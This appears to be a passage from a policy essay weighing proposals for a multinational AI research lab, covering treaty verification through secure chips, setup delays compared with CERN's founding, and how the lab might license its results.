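A lab that avoided all work of military or commercial value might attract many members but have no effect on frontier AI companies. Yet cheap research sometimes affects decisions with very high stakes. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) cites RAND, whose researchers and their associates spent about fifteen years developing concepts such as deterrence and second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The paper proposes a similar institute for AI, with about 14 resident scholars and a budget of $12 million a year. The institute would not need frontier models, so no company could stop its work by denying it access.

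Such research matters most when it lets rivals do something they both want but can't yet do safely. Brundage suggests joint work on chips that report their location or reveal tampering. The United States can now either sell advanced chips to a country it distrusts and lose track of them, or refuse to sell. More secure chips would give it other choices, and Nvidia might sell more as a result. The same features would also help inspectors check a treaty. A joint lab could develop them without seeing anyone's best model, but they would have no effect until chip makers adopted them.

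*A CERN for AI is a distraction* correctly argues that the lab would have much less influence if it only produced tests that developers were free to ignore. But enforcement depends partly on research, because inspectors need a reliable way to find a secret training run, and a government can't enforce a limit that nobody knows how to measure. A lab that worked on verification would therefore be more useful to a future treaty than one that added another benchmark.

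Setup time is a problem for any new organisation. Seifert calculates in *All sounds good except when you look* that CERN took almost four and a half years from de Broglie's proposal to the ratification of its Convention. If an AI lab took as long, counting from the end of 2026, it would start in mid-2031, after the earliest date Negele and colleagues forecast for AI that matches people at most economically useful mental work. Governments could move faster by expanding an existing institute or lending it computers, as EFAI's founders plan to do.

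Success may also raise the stakes of low-stakes research. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes reliable AI as an unmet market need that a partnership of several countries could fill. A method that made AI much more reliable would improve safety, but every developer would want it, and the lab's members might disagree about whether to publish or sell it. EFAI's founders want both open science and new companies, and they have not yet decided how to license the lab's results and models.
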